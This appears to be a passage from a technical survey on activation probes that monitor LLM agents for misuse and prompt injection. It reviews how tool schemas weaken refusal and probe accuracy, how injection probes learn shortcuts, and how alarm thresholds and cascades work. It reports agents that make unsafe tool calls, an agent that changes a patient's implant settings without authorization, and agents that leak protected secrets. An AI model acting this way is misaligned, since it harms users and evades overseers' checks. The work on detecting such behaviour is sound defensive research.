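| Full agent input, with the tools described in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Full agent input, with nonsense words in the schemas | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

The schemas caused the largest drop in probe performance in all three models, and the padded chat inputs show that length alone explains little of it. Rewriting the schemas as plain text, with the same tool names and explanations but no JSON structure or type declarations, restored most of the lost performance on Llama and Mistral and about half on Qwen. Replacing the meaningful words with invented ones while keeping the structure had little effect on the drop. Most of the drop therefore comes from the format. Pan and colleagues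 suggest that training in tool use teaches models to associate schemas with taking action.

Refitting the direction on agent inputs raised Llama's AUROC from 0.740 to 0.834, recovering about half of the loss. The other half remained even though the training data now matched the agent format, so the agent context made harmful and benign requests harder to separate along a difference of means on this model and at this position.

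Pan and colleagues measured the average change in Llama's activations when the same tools appear as schemas instead of plain text. For harmful requests, this change pointed away from the chat-derived direction at every layer. For benign requests, it pointed away from that direction in the earlier layers and towards it in the later ones. In the later layers, schemas therefore lower the scores of harmful requests and raise those of benign ones, which narrows the gap between them.

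While Llama generated its reply, they also subtracted the change for harmful requests from its activations. At moderate strength, refusals of harmful requests rose from 5% to 47.5%, and harmful tool calls fell from 95% to 45%. At twice that strength, 77.5% of the outputs were malformed. The result at moderate strength is good evidence that the schema format contributes to compliance, although the test probably used only about 40 requests, judging by the percentages.

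In one proposed defence, the model first judges the request with the tools described in plain text. If it finds the request acceptable, the agent runs with the original schemas. Across four models, this raised the average refusal rate on AgentHarm from 24% to 71%, while a judging step that used schemas raised it to only 45%. A developer could run a probe on the same plain-text input, but the model would have to process the context twice, so the probe would lose much of its compute advantage.

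### Refusal can weaken while harmfulness remains

Pan and colleagues read the activation just before the reply begins. Zhao and colleagues found that in chat, the activation at this position mainly reflects refusal, so some of the drop in AUROC may come from weaker refusal. Llama's refusal rate on the same harmful requests fell from 58% in chat to 3% as an agent. AUROC might drop less for a probe that reads the end of the request, where the activation mainly reflects harmfulness.

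Whether a probe has learned harmfulness or refusal matters more when the model has tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta (2026) gave five models the same requests with and without tools. Of the harmful requests that the models refused in text, 10% to 52% led to unsafe tool calls under ordinary prompting with tools. A lower score along the refusal direction predicted an unsafe call, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86. A misuse probe that had learned refusal would therefore tend to give its lowest scores to the harmful requests that the agent carries out.

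Restoring the refusal signal to its text-only level prevented only some of the unsafe tool calls, mostly by suppressing tool use. Gupta concludes that this signal explains only part of the difference between chat and tool use.

### A chat-trained harm direction on AgentHarm

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of transfer from chat to tools in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*. They gave AgentHarm's harmful and benign requests to eight open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. In the chat version, the model had no tools and had to answer in prose, while in the tool version it had the relevant tools and was told to use them. Intermediate versions separated the effects of the agent's system prompt, the visible tools and the instruction to act.

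The refusal rate for harmful requests fell on every model, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. The system prompt alone had little consistent effect. Showing the model the tools while still telling it to answer in prose accounted for 35% to 88% of the total drop, which is consistent with Pan and colleagues' finding that tool schemas matter most.

Rodríguez and colleagues then fitted a harm direction on the chat versions of some requests and tested it on the tool versions of others. The first three results columns in the table show AUROC for separating harmful from benign requests.

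| Model | Chat direction on chat | Chat direction on tools | Tool direction on tools | Cosine similarity of the directions | Refusal rate, chat | Refusal rate, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.943 | 0.896 | 0.868 | 0.54 | 97.1% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.944 | 0.913 | 0.921 | 0.61 | 96.8% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.947 | 0.809 | 0.892 | 0.22 | 94.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.937 | 0.894 | 0.887 | 0.26 | 89.2% | 60.7% |
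| Ministral-3-8B | 0.930 | 0.867 | 0.820 | 0.47 | 72.5% | 45.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.911 | 0.825 | 0.890 | 0.25 | 93.5% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.917 | 0.879 | 0.892 | 0.22 | 94.5% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.811 | 0.758 | 0.735 | 0.71 | 99.8% | 79.4% |

The chat direction lost about six AUROC points on average when tools were present. On four of the eight models, it ranked the tool versions slightly better than a direction fitted on those versions did. Qwen3-32B shows most clearly that harmfulness and refusal can change separately, since its refusal rate fell by two thirds while the chat direction's AUROC fell by only three points.

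These results are more favourable than Pan and colleagues', particularly for Qwen3-8B, where the chat direction had an AUROC of 0.896 on tool inputs, against 0.786 in theirs. The studies used different requests and tools, and Pan and colleagues' benign requests were minimal rewrites of the harmful ones. Both studies found a large drop on Llama-3.1-8B.

The chat direction transferred surprisingly well to tool inputs, given how much it differs from the tool direction. On Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine similarity between the two was 0.22. If the activations formed round clouds, the earlier formula would predict an AUROC of about 0.61, but the measured value was 0.81. The angle between two directions is a poor guide to transfer here, as it is for probes moved between models.

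A threshold set on chat prompts may miss more harmful requests when tools are added, even if the probe ranks requests as well as before. In the seven models without gpt-oss-20b's mixture-of-experts design, 81% to 100% of requests scored lower on the harm direction in the tool version, by an average of 0.69 to 1.25 standard deviations. If harmful scores follow a bell curve and tools lower every score by one standard deviation, a threshold that catches 90% of harmful requests in chat catches only 61% with tools. The shift was no larger than along random directions, so it is not specific to harm, but it still affects a fixed threshold. Tsatsos found a similar problem when moving a threshold between chat datasets.

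Lower harm scores only partly explain why models refuse less often with tools. When Rodríguez and colleagues compared chat and tool versions of requests with similar harm scores, the models still refused the tool versions less often. The gap was widest among the third of requests with the lowest harm scores, where refusal rates differed by 43 to 98 percentage points. With tools, a request had to look considerably more harmful before the model refused it. A monitor that measures harmfulness could flag many of the requests that models refuse in chat but not with tools.

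### How far the direct test reaches

Rodríguez and colleagues took both the chat and tool versions of their requests from AgentHarm, so a probe trained on an ordinary chat dataset would face a change in topic and wording as well as format. The harmful goal is usually explicit in AgentHarm's opening message, and the researchers read the activation before the agent had written anything. They ran the agents over multiple turns to check refusal rates, which were broadly similar, but the harm scores cover only the start of each run.

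A smaller experiment used requests to send someone information about a third party. Directions fitted and tested in the same format reached an AUROC of at least 0.965 for both chat and tools. Wording may account for much of this, since the harmful requests asked for private details and the benign ones explicitly excluded them.

No published study appears to have trained a harmfulness probe on ordinary chat data and then reported its catch rate and false positive rate on complete AgentHarm runs. Two studies come close in other settings. One of them, *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025), applied chat-trained probes to web-navigation agents that had failed to refuse harmful tasks. The average token score was still positive, because explicit terms such as "hacking tools" scored highly. Requests that avoided such terms might not have scored positive.

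Chen and colleagues trained a harmfulness probe on 8,797 chat examples, on which it was 91% accurate. When they applied it to a deep research agent, the agent scored as harmful only at its final writing stage. A separate refusal probe still indicated non-refusal at that stage, so the agent's activations were classified as harmful but did not lead to a refusal. However, the harmful training examples included detailed answers to harmful questions, and the agent's final report is the same kind of answer. The probe may have responded to harmful text, as in training, and not to the searches that made the report possible.

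## Training probes on agent trajectories

Probes trained on chat lose some of the harmfulness signal when tools are added to the context, and may miss unsafe tool use altogether. Training on labelled agent runs may help, since a few dozen labelled examples from the target domains improved the stakes probes of McKenzie and colleagues. But agent runs differ in many ways besides harm, including their length, their tools and how far the agent has got, and a probe can rely on any difference that happens to match the labels.

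### TACIT, a probe for whole trajectories

The near-perpendicular directions for harmful content and unsafe tool use led Jiao and Anderson to build TACIT, a classifier that learns to weigh both. TACIT passes the complete record of a run, including the system prompt, tool schemas and tool results, once through an open model such as Qwen3-4B, which generates no text. From one layer it takes the activation at the last token and the mean activation over all *N* tokens, and joins them into one vector:

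$$x = \left[\,h_N\,;\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} h_j\right], \qquad s = \sigma(u \cdot \tilde{x} + c)$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is *x* with each number rescaled to a common range, and logistic regression fits the weights *u* and the constant *c*. An activation in Qwen3-4B has 2,560 numbers, so the probe has only 5,121 parameters. The probe worked best at layer 22 of 36.

The training and test data come from six benchmarks with 9,487 trajectories, of which 3,996 are unsafe. Jiao and Anderson set aside a fifth of all trajectories for testing and kept those with the same scenario and user request on the same side of the split. They gave the safe and unsafe classes of each benchmark equal weight in training so the largest benchmark would not dominate.

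They report macro-F1, which is the average of two F1 scores, one for the unsafe class and one for the safe class. For each class,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where *TP* counts the trajectories correctly assigned to the class, *FP* those wrongly assigned to it, and *FN* those that belong to it but went to the other class. The averaging matters when one class is rare. In AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, 369 of the 2,075 runs are unsafe. A classifier that calls every run safe is 82% accurate, but its F1 is 90 for the safe class and 0 for the unsafe class (on a scale to 100), so its macro-F1 is 45.

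On the test trajectories, the linear probe on Qwen3-4B had a mean macro-F1 of 80.7. A refined version that combines selected numbers from many layers reached 86.2. The best open guard model, AgentDoG, scored 62.3 with its released decision rule and 65.5 when Jiao and Anderson tuned its threshold for each benchmark.

Most of this lead probably comes from the training labels rather than from reading activations. TACIT was trained on other runs from the same six benchmarks, while the guards had not necessarily been trained on any of them. When Jiao and Anderson fine-tuned all of Qwen3-4B on the same training data to write "safe" or "unsafe", it scored 84.2, above the linear probe and only two points below the refined one. Training the probe still took only about a sixth of the time, which is a large practical advantage.

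### The cost of a separate backbone

TACIT runs its own copy of Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B, called the backbone, over the text of the agent's trajectory and reads the backbone's activations instead of the agent's. This takes far more compute than an ordinary probe, which reuses activations the monitored model has already produced. With Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters has to process the whole record, although it can stop at layer 22 and skip about 39% of the work. TACIT is still fast for a guard model. In Jiao and Anderson's timing test, it took 40 milliseconds per trajectory, compared with 53 for AgentDoG and 215 for Qwen3Guard.

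In return, TACIT can monitor agents whose activations only their developers can read. On the OpenAgentSafety benchmark, whose runs came from five other agents, including GPT-4o, the probe scored 67.9, more than 24 points above the best guard. Replaying another model's run in this way can also reveal dishonesty. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe that reads the activations of an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as the model processes runs by Gemini agents. The probe's AUROC for falsification was 0.979, but it caught only 57% of the dishonest runs at a 2% false positive rate on neutral turns, and 19% at a 1% rate.

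A separate backbone reads only the recorded text, so it may fail to connect steps that the stronger agent connected. TACIT also reads at most 16,384 tokens and cuts the middle out of anything longer. In a long attack made of innocent-looking steps, the cut text may include the theft of the password that the agent uses at the end.

### Performance on unfamiliar benchmarks

A developer can't collect training trajectories for every kind of misuse in advance, so it is more relevant to test on a benchmark left out of training. Jiao and Anderson trained on five benchmarks and tested on the sixth, rotating through all six. The table shows macro-F1 for TACIT on Qwen3-4B, with AgentDoG for comparison.

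| Test benchmark | Linear probe, benchmark in training | Linear probe, benchmark held out | Refined, benchmark held out | AgentDoG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 95.0 | 85.4 | 89.4 | 91.7 |
| TraceSafe | 77.5 | 41.7 | 48.3 | 43.3 |
| ATBench | 93.5 | 59.8 | 58.7 | 61.3 |
| ASSEBench | 85.2 | 73.5 | 84.3 | 79.4 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 67.9 | 56.2 | 57.3 | 49.3 |
| AgentDojo | 65.1 | 58.8 | 56.2 | 41.5 |
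| Mean | 80.7 | 62.6 | 65.7 | 61.1 |

The linear probe's average falls by 18 points, leaving it barely ahead of AgentDoG. On the Llama backbone, the probe averages 58.3, below AgentDoG, but the refined version still leads with 63.5.

The result on TraceSafe is the most discouraging. Its two classes are nearly equal in size, so random guessing would score about 50, and both versions of TACIT score below that. Activations do separate the matched TraceSafe pairs described earlier, so they contain information about at least some of its risks, but the probe did not learn to detect it from the other five benchmarks. On AgentDojo, the Llama version scored 45.5, about the same as labeling every run safe.

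Macro-F1 depends on the threshold, so some of the loss may come from a shift in scores. Tuning the threshold raised Qwen3Guard's average from 38.4 to 54.4 on the main test. It might also help TACIT on a new benchmark if labelled runs were available.

Even a good average on these benchmarks would be limited evidence about deliberate misuse. Jiao and Anderson counted the unsafe runs in five of them by type of risk. Prompt injection accounts for 1,085 labels, and mismatches between a call and its tool's interface account for 704. The category that covers harmful requests, jailbreaks and misinformation accounts for only 131, and fraud and credential abuse account for another 75.

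### Scoring individual steps

A probe trained on labels for whole runs doesn't learn when to intervene. In one of Jiao and Anderson's examples, a patient asks an agent to optimize the settings of a neural implant, and the agent changes them without authorization. TACIT's score was already 0.81 before the agent had done anything, and rose to 0.90 when it changed the settings. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would have stopped the agent at the start, even if the agent had been about to ask for permission.

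Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent MechSuits*, trained probes on individual steps instead. They ran agents based on three small open models on 98 malicious and 96 benign command-line tasks inside isolated containers. In the malicious tasks, the user usually asks for the attack, so they are much closer to deliberate misuse than most of TACIT's data. A step counted as harmful if the agent's output directly performed, wrote or triggered an unsafe operation, such as installing a backdoor, while a refusal counted as benign. The probe reads the last token before the agent writes its next command, so it predicts whether that command will be harmful.

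None of the test tasks appeared in training. The counts in the table are calculated from the accuracy and F1 that Luo and colleagues report.

| Agent's model | Accuracy | Harmful steps missed | Benign steps flagged | Best language-model judge or guard, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.2% | 2 of 241 | 2 of 228 | 96.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 97.5% | 1 of 78 | 5 of 158 | 94.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 95.3% | 1 of 14 | 3 of 72 | 89.5% |

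These results are impressive for unfamiliar tasks. Luo and colleagues also wrote benign steps that imitate the syntax of malicious commands, so that the probe could not rely on syntax alone. But the selection of steps makes the test easier than live monitoring. The test includes every step of the benign tasks, but only the clearly harmful steps and the refusals from the malicious tasks. It leaves out the directory listings and other routine work that an attacker's agent does in between. A probe could therefore do well by detecting that the task is malicious and that the agent is not about to refuse, without detecting whether the particular step is harmful.

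The researchers also tested whether the same probe could predict later harm by applying it to the step just before each harmful one. It flagged 12 of 13 such steps on Llama and 30 of 31 on Qwen. They describe this as preliminary evidence that activations contain an early warning. The result also suggests that the probe recognizes malicious tasks, because a probe that responded only to harmful steps should not flag the preparatory ones. However, both sets contain only positive examples, so a probe that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Distinguishing these explanations would require the probe's scores on all the routine steps of malicious tasks, including those long before any harm.

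Agents protected by a full system that steers their activations after an alarm still completed 91% to 96% of the benign tasks they could do without it, despite false alarms. The probe was unreliable when the user's task was benign and the harmful instruction came from the environment, so training on malicious users evidently did not prepare it for prompt injection.

### Exposure and commitment

Research on prompt injection has examined more closely what agent-trained probes learn. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) distinguishes exposure, where an attacker's text is in the agent's context, from commitment, where the agent goes on to obey it. A probe can detect exposure without predicting commitment.

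The main experiment used AgentDojo's simulated office, in which an agent handles email, calendars and files. Sinha paired each of 40 user tasks with each of six injected instructions and added 40 runs without an attack. In one case, the user asks when the next yoga class is, and text planted in the calendar tells the agent to send an email first. Qwen2.5-7B made the attacker's tool call in 141 of the 240 attacked runs.

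A probe trained to separate the 141 unsafe runs from all the others learned to detect exposure to an attack. It ranked every attacked-but-safe run above every clean one (AUROC 1.000), but its AUROC was only 0.629 for separating runs in which the agent obeyed the attack from those in which it did not. At a threshold of 0.5, it raised an early alarm on all 141 unsafe runs and on all 99 runs in which the agent ignored the attack.

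This follows from the training contrast. Let *e* be the average change in the activation when injected text is present, and *m* the further change when the agent is about to obey it. If a share *q* of the negative examples are clean, the difference of means is

$$w = (e + m) - (1-q)\,e = m + q\,e$$

In Sinha's data, 40 of the 139 negatives were clean, so *q* is about 0.29. Suppose the commitment vector *m* has length 1 and the exposure vector *e* has length 10 and is perpendicular to *m*. Exposure then raises a run's score by about 29 points and commitment raises it by 1, so ordinary variation in how strongly the model represents the injected text hides the effect of commitment. If every training run contains an injection, *q* is 0 and only *m* remains.

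Sinha retrained on attacked runs alone and scored only the steps before the tool call. A logistic-regression probe trained this way reached an AUROC of 0.853. The original probe's 0.629 is not directly comparable, because that probe used a simpler classifier based on class averages and was scored on every step. With the simpler classifier and only the steps before the tool call, training on attacked runs alone raised AUROC from 0.672 to 0.763. Switching to logistic regression raised it further, to 0.853.

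The activations gave little or no advantage here. A word-count classifier trained on the same runs scored 0.855 using only the visible text. The table shows the results for three models. Figures in parentheses come from a stricter test on user tasks that were absent from training.

| Model | Exposure, mixed training | Commitment, mixed training | Commitment, probe trained on attacked runs | Commitment, word counts trained on attacked runs |
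|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 0.672 | 0.853 (0.795) | 0.855 (0.780) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.282 | 0.835 | 0.896 (0.856) | 0.945 (0.806) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.957 | 0.785 | 0.912 (0.905) | 0.921 (0.905) |

Probes trained on the same mixed contrast learned different things on different models. On Mistral, the probe learned commitment fairly well but ranked exposure backwards. Only 40 of Mistral's 353 negatives were clean, which makes *q* about 0.11. If *m* also points partly away from *e* in that model, the exposure term is too small to offset this, and exposure lowers the score. A developer therefore can't assume that a training recipe checked on one model will produce a probe that learns the same thing on another.

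Asking the model worked less well than training a probe. When Sinha had Qwen estimate how likely it was to comply, its estimates had an AUROC of only 0.615, although it could tell nearly perfectly whether an attack was present.

### Clean twins and look-alikes

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that probes meant to detect exposure to injected text often relied on conversation position and text length. The usual positive example is the moment just after an agent reads injected text, and the usual negatives are other moments in the same attacked runs. Injections in AgentDojo tend to arrive at predictable points and make the tool output longer. A classifier using only four numbers for conversation position and three for text lengths therefore reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. The probes scored 0.97 to 1.00, which looks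 much less impressive next to that baseline.

To remove these clues, the researchers paired each attack with the same moment in a clean run, which is a run of the same task without the injection. They also made look-alikes, which keep the attacker's formatted block but replace the request with a harmless notice. In another test, they replaced the injection with a harmless instruction to a human reader, such as a reminder to bring a laptop. They then trained new probes with clean runs and look-alikes among the negative examples and some unformatted attacks among the positives.

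The table gives the share of cases flagged at the default threshold, as a median across six open models. "New" means the probe's training data contained nothing from the application, including its tools and tasks.

| Case | Standard probe, seen applications | Matched training, seen applications | Standard probe, new applications | Matched training, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
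| Harmless look-alikes | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attacks without formatting | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The standard probe caught nearly all the attacks partly because it flagged nearly everything that resembled one. With only the classifier changed, the probe still flagged 59% of clean twins and 95% of look-alikes in seen applications, so most of the improvement came from the data. More benign data helps less if it leaves a shortcut intact. With the same classifier and layer throughout, adding clean twins reduced false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of clean moments from other positions reduced them only to 45%.

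Matched training is only a partial fix. All the training look-alikes used one attack format, and in two other formats the new probe still flagged 49% of harmless notices in seen applications. In new applications it missed 42% of unformatted attacks. The standard probe's weakness is also much less visible at a threshold strict enough to flag only 1% of ordinary tool outputs, because most clean twins score below it. When such a threshold was set on a new application's own traffic, the standard probe caught 87% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, while the new probe caught 74%. The benefit of matched training therefore depends on the threshold and on how much harmless text in real traffic resembles an attack.

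A probe trained only on benign runs can also fail under attack. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari (2026) trained probes on ordinary use to detect incorrect tool actions. When an attack overrode the system's instructions, three simple measures of the model's uncertainty ranked errors better than the probe.

### From prompt injection to deliberate misuse

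The effect of the training contrast should carry over to misuse by the user, because it follows from how a probe learns. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) provides direct evidence from chat. Schwarz trained probe directions on blatantly harmful requests and ordinary instructions, then tested them on 70 pairs of harmful and legitimate requests about the same subject, such as deploying malware and analysing it. Across the five models, AUROC fell from at least 0.996 on the broad test to between 0.70 and 0.86 on these pairs. At the original thresholds, the probes caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones.

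Schwarz trained probes on matched pairs for three models, and this restored the distinction on all three. The probes trained on broad data had evidently learned to recognize dangerous subjects, much as the probes trained on Sinha's mixed data learned to detect exposure. Word-count classifiers also did worse on the matched pairs, so this weakness isn't specific to classifiers that use activations.

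Agent training data could easily have the same flaw. A probe can learn to detect tools instead of harm if the harmful runs involve network scanners and stolen passwords while the benign ones involve calendars and invoices. It can likewise learn to detect length if the attacks take 60 steps and the benign tasks take ten. Adding thousands of runs with the same differences would not correct either mistake.

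*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) shows that even with careful matching, a probe may not detect whether an action is authorized. In the experiment, one agent repeatedly presses another to reveal a secret, such as an access token, that its operator has told it to protect. A probe reads the second agent's activations before each reply and predicts whether the reply will leak the secret. To keep the probe from relying on the scenario or the stage of the conversation, Raghav compared each leaking reply only with other replies from the same scenario and round. The probe's AUROC on Qwen3-32B was still 0.98, but a word-count classifier trained on the same replies scored 0.96. The probe also flagged disclosures that the operator permitted, so it was mostly detecting that a disclosure was coming rather than that it broke a rule. A misuse probe could likewise detect database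 exports without distinguishing users who have a right to the data from those who don't.

The numbers from the injection studies do not carry over to deliberate misuse. An injection is a foreign passage that arrives at an identifiable moment, so near-perfect detection of exposure is possible and researchers can easily produce a matching run without the injection. In deliberate misuse, the harmful goal comes from the user and may shape the whole run. If a researcher replaces it with a legitimate goal, the agent may take different steps from the beginning, so the two runs would no longer match.

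Exposure to a harmful instruction also means something different in misuse than in prompt injection. When an agent ignores an injected instruction, an alarm is mostly a nuisance because the user did nothing wrong. But a user's request to rob a company is evidence about the user even if the agent refuses, so the developer may still want an alarm. A misuse monitor may therefore need separate scores for what the user is asking for and what the agent is about to do.

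Some misuse has no single harmful step to label. In *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate real phone apps. The tasks included mass reporting of a rival's posts, where each report looks ordinary and the harm comes from repetition. They also found that misuse may register less strongly in a model when it acts as an agent. One model, GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, recognized 68.8% of the misuse instructions when asked to judge them, but carried out almost all of them when they were given as tasks. Neurons associated with safety were much less active in the agent version. Training on agent runs might teach a probe to use the weaker signal, but nobody has tested this with a misuse probe on these tasks.

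### Controls for a misuse probe

None of these studies tests a probe trained on agent trajectories on deliberate misuse with all four of these controls: matched benign tasks, unfamiliar tools, unfamiliar benchmarks and a trained text baseline. Each control rules out a different explanation for a high score.

The benign tasks should use the same tools as the harmful ones, with similar commands, vocabulary and length. A good pair would be two agents that scan the same simulated network and log in to the same database, one for a tester whose contract covers those machines and the other for an intruder with a stolen password. The contract should sometimes cover the wrong machines, or the probe could learn to detect the word "contract". The test should also include harmful requests that the agent refuses, and the routine steps of malicious runs. Evaluators should compare scores at the same stage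 of each run, as in Raghav's experiment, so that a probe can't score better by detecting how far the agent has got.

Testing on unfamiliar tools shows whether the probe has learned more than the tool names and schemas in its training data. Holding out tasks is not enough if the tools stay the same, as in Luo and colleagues' study, where the training and test tasks all used the same command line. When Sinha moved the retrained probe from the simulated office to a travel-booking application with different tools and attack goals, its AUROC fell from 0.853 to 0.684. The simpler classifier based on class averages scored 0.837 there, so the probe that performs best on familiar tools may not be the best one to deploy, although the travel-booking test had only 15 unsafe runs.

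An unfamiliar benchmark changes the tools, who wrote the tasks, which agent ran them and what the labels mean. TACIT's 18-point fall shows how much a probe can depend on these details. A benchmark held out to test a misuse probe should consist mainly of misuse, because better detection of injections alone could raise the average over TACIT's six benchmarks.

The text baseline must train on the same labels as the probe. In Raghav's experiment, the probe had an AUROC of 0.98, while a language model that read the conversation without any training on the task had 0.75. A trained word-count classifier reached 0.96, so most of the probe's advantage over the language model came from the labels. Comparing the probe only with the language model would have exaggerated the importance of the activations. A second baseline should see only the number of steps, the text lengths and the names of the tools.

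A probe that only ties with the text baseline may still be useful, because it may transfer better or take less compute to run. Kale and Vishwanath's text filter separated attacks from their clean counterparts at least as well as their probe did. But on new applications, with the threshold kept from the training applications, the filter caught 38% of the attacks that had fooled the agent and the probe caught 82%. The comparison should therefore include unfamiliar applications, with the threshold fixed beforehand.

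## Thresholds, false alarms and second-stage classifiers

A monitor needs a rule for turning a probe's score into an action. The rule in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) raises an alarm at the first step where the score crosses a fixed threshold. The system can then stop the model, pass the case to a stronger classifier or send it to a human reviewer. A false alarm does less harm if it triggers the stronger classifier, which uses a little extra computation, than if it stops the model, which can ruin hours of a customer's work.

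### Base rates

In the earlier example of a service with 100 cases of misuse among 1,000,000 exchanges, even a probe that catches 90% of the misuse would raise about 10,000 false alarms and only 90 true ones at a 1% false positive rate, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. If the false positive rate fell to 0.1% and the catch rate stayed the same, the probe would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and about one alarm in 12 would be real.

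In general, if π is the share of traffic that is misuse, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,(1-\text{FNR})}{\pi\,(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

For half of the alarms in this example to be real, the probe could flag only about one benign exchange in 11,000.

The rarity of misuse also changes what a score means. If a developer trains a probe on equal numbers of harmful and benign examples, a well-calibrated score of 0.99 means the odds are 99 to 1 that an example from that mixture is harmful. In the traffic above, the odds before seeing the score are 1 to 9,999 instead of 1 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 99 gives about 1 to 101, so an exchange that scores 0.99 has about a 1% chance of being misuse.

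Reviewing 10,000 alarms at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) notes that agent monitors often use permissive thresholds or broad criteria to avoid missing unsafe behaviour. It also warns that repeated false alarms make people less willing to respond to later alarms. People would then stop fewer attacks even if the probe's catch rate stayed the same.

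### Error weights in the Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by giving each kind of error a weight and minimising the weighted average on validation data. They then used the same average on the test data to rank classifiers. Their reported totals match this formula:

$$\text{weighted error} = \frac{50\,F_{\text{ordinary}} + 2\,F_{\text{hard}} + 5\,M}{57}$$

Here $F_{\text{ordinary}}$ is the average false positive rate on ordinary traffic, $F_{\text{hard}}$ the average false positive rate on hard negatives, and $M$ the average miss rate over five sets of attacks. The selected probe's rates are about 1.0%, 9.1% and 16.5%, which give a weighted error of about 2.6%, more than half of it from missed attacks.

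In the traffic described above, the weights treat one missed attack as being as bad as about 1,000 false alarms, even though they count one percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic as much as ten points of missed attacks. One point of false alarms is about 10,000 false alarms, while ten points of missed attacks is ten attacks.

In an earlier version of the study, the weight on misses was 1 instead of 5, which lowers this ratio to 200. Kramár and colleagues changed it because the resulting thresholds missed too many attacks. With the lower weight, the selected probe missed 39% of the escalating conversations, compared with 26% at the final weight. The change also reordered the classifiers:

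| Classifier | Weighted error, misses weighted 5 | Weighted error, misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 2.04% | 1.32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the text | 2.21% | 0.94% |
| Rolling attention window (selected) | 2.64% | 0.88% |
| Attention | 3.53% | 0.94% |
| Linear, mean | 6.18% | 1.63% |
| Linear, moving average | 8.63% | 3.90% |

Flash gives a verdict without an adjustable threshold, so it makes the same mistakes in both columns. It has the lowest error of all the classifiers in the study when misses are weighted 5, but seven others beat it when misses are weighted 1, including an attention probe that misses 92% of the long attacks. The moving average catches nearly all of those attacks, but its false alarms put it far below the attention probe, even at the final weights.

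A developer who cares mainly about long agent sessions therefore shouldn't choose a probe by its overall rank. The weight of 2 on hard negatives also means that flagging an extra 25% of benign security questions counts no more than flagging an extra 1% of ordinary traffic. That weighting may be reasonable for a general chatbot, but not for a coding agent that security teams use every day.

### A cascade with two thresholds

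At the final weights, Flash made fewer weighted errors than the selected probe, but running it on every prompt costs over 10,000 times as much. A cascade uses Flash only when the probe is uncertain. If $s$ is the probe's score, the rule is

$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{benign} & \text{if } s \le \tau_1 \\ \text{the language model's verdict} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } s \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

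With thresholds of −2 and 3, the system lets a prompt scoring −5 through and flags one scoring 6, both without running Flash. If a prompt scores 1, the language model Flash classifies the text, and its classification is final. Flash can therefore correct the probe only when a score falls between the two thresholds, so the system misses any attack that scores below −2.

To choose the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start with a policy that sends every prompt to the language model. They then hand prompts over to the probe, beginning at the two ends of its score range. Letting the probe pass the $k$ lowest-scoring prompts as benign changes the total error by

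$$L(k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\ell_i^{\text{benign}} - \ell_i^{\text{LM}}\right)$$

where $\ell_i^{\text{benign}}$ is the weighted loss from calling prompt $i$ benign and $\ell_i^{\text{LM}}$ is the loss from using the language model's verdict. A similar sum covers the highest-scoring prompts, which the probe calls harmful. Because the two ends don't affect each other, the procedure can always take the handover that adds the least error for each language-model call it saves. Some handovers reduce the error, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong.

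The best cascade sent about 8% of cases to Flash and had a lower weighted error than either Flash or the probe alone. Sending more cases to Flash increased the error. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly one fiftieth of its cost.

The saving is large on any of these figures, but they don't fit together well. If every prompt cost the same to check, deferring 8% would cost about a twelfth as much as using Flash on everything. An appendix to the study puts the deferral rate at the best point at about 3%, which would cost about a thirtieth as much. The one-fiftieth figure may describe a cheaper setting that still beats Flash, or the deferred prompts may be shorter than average.

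The improvement in accuracy is much less certain. The 95% confidence intervals of most settings overlap, and the researchers warn against reading much into how the settings rank. Much of the uncertainty comes from the probes' random starting weights. The researchers trained each design 100 times and kept the version that did best on the validation data, so another 100 training runs could produce a noticeably better or worse probe. They also varied the deferral rate on the test data, which makes the best setting look slightly better than it would on new data.

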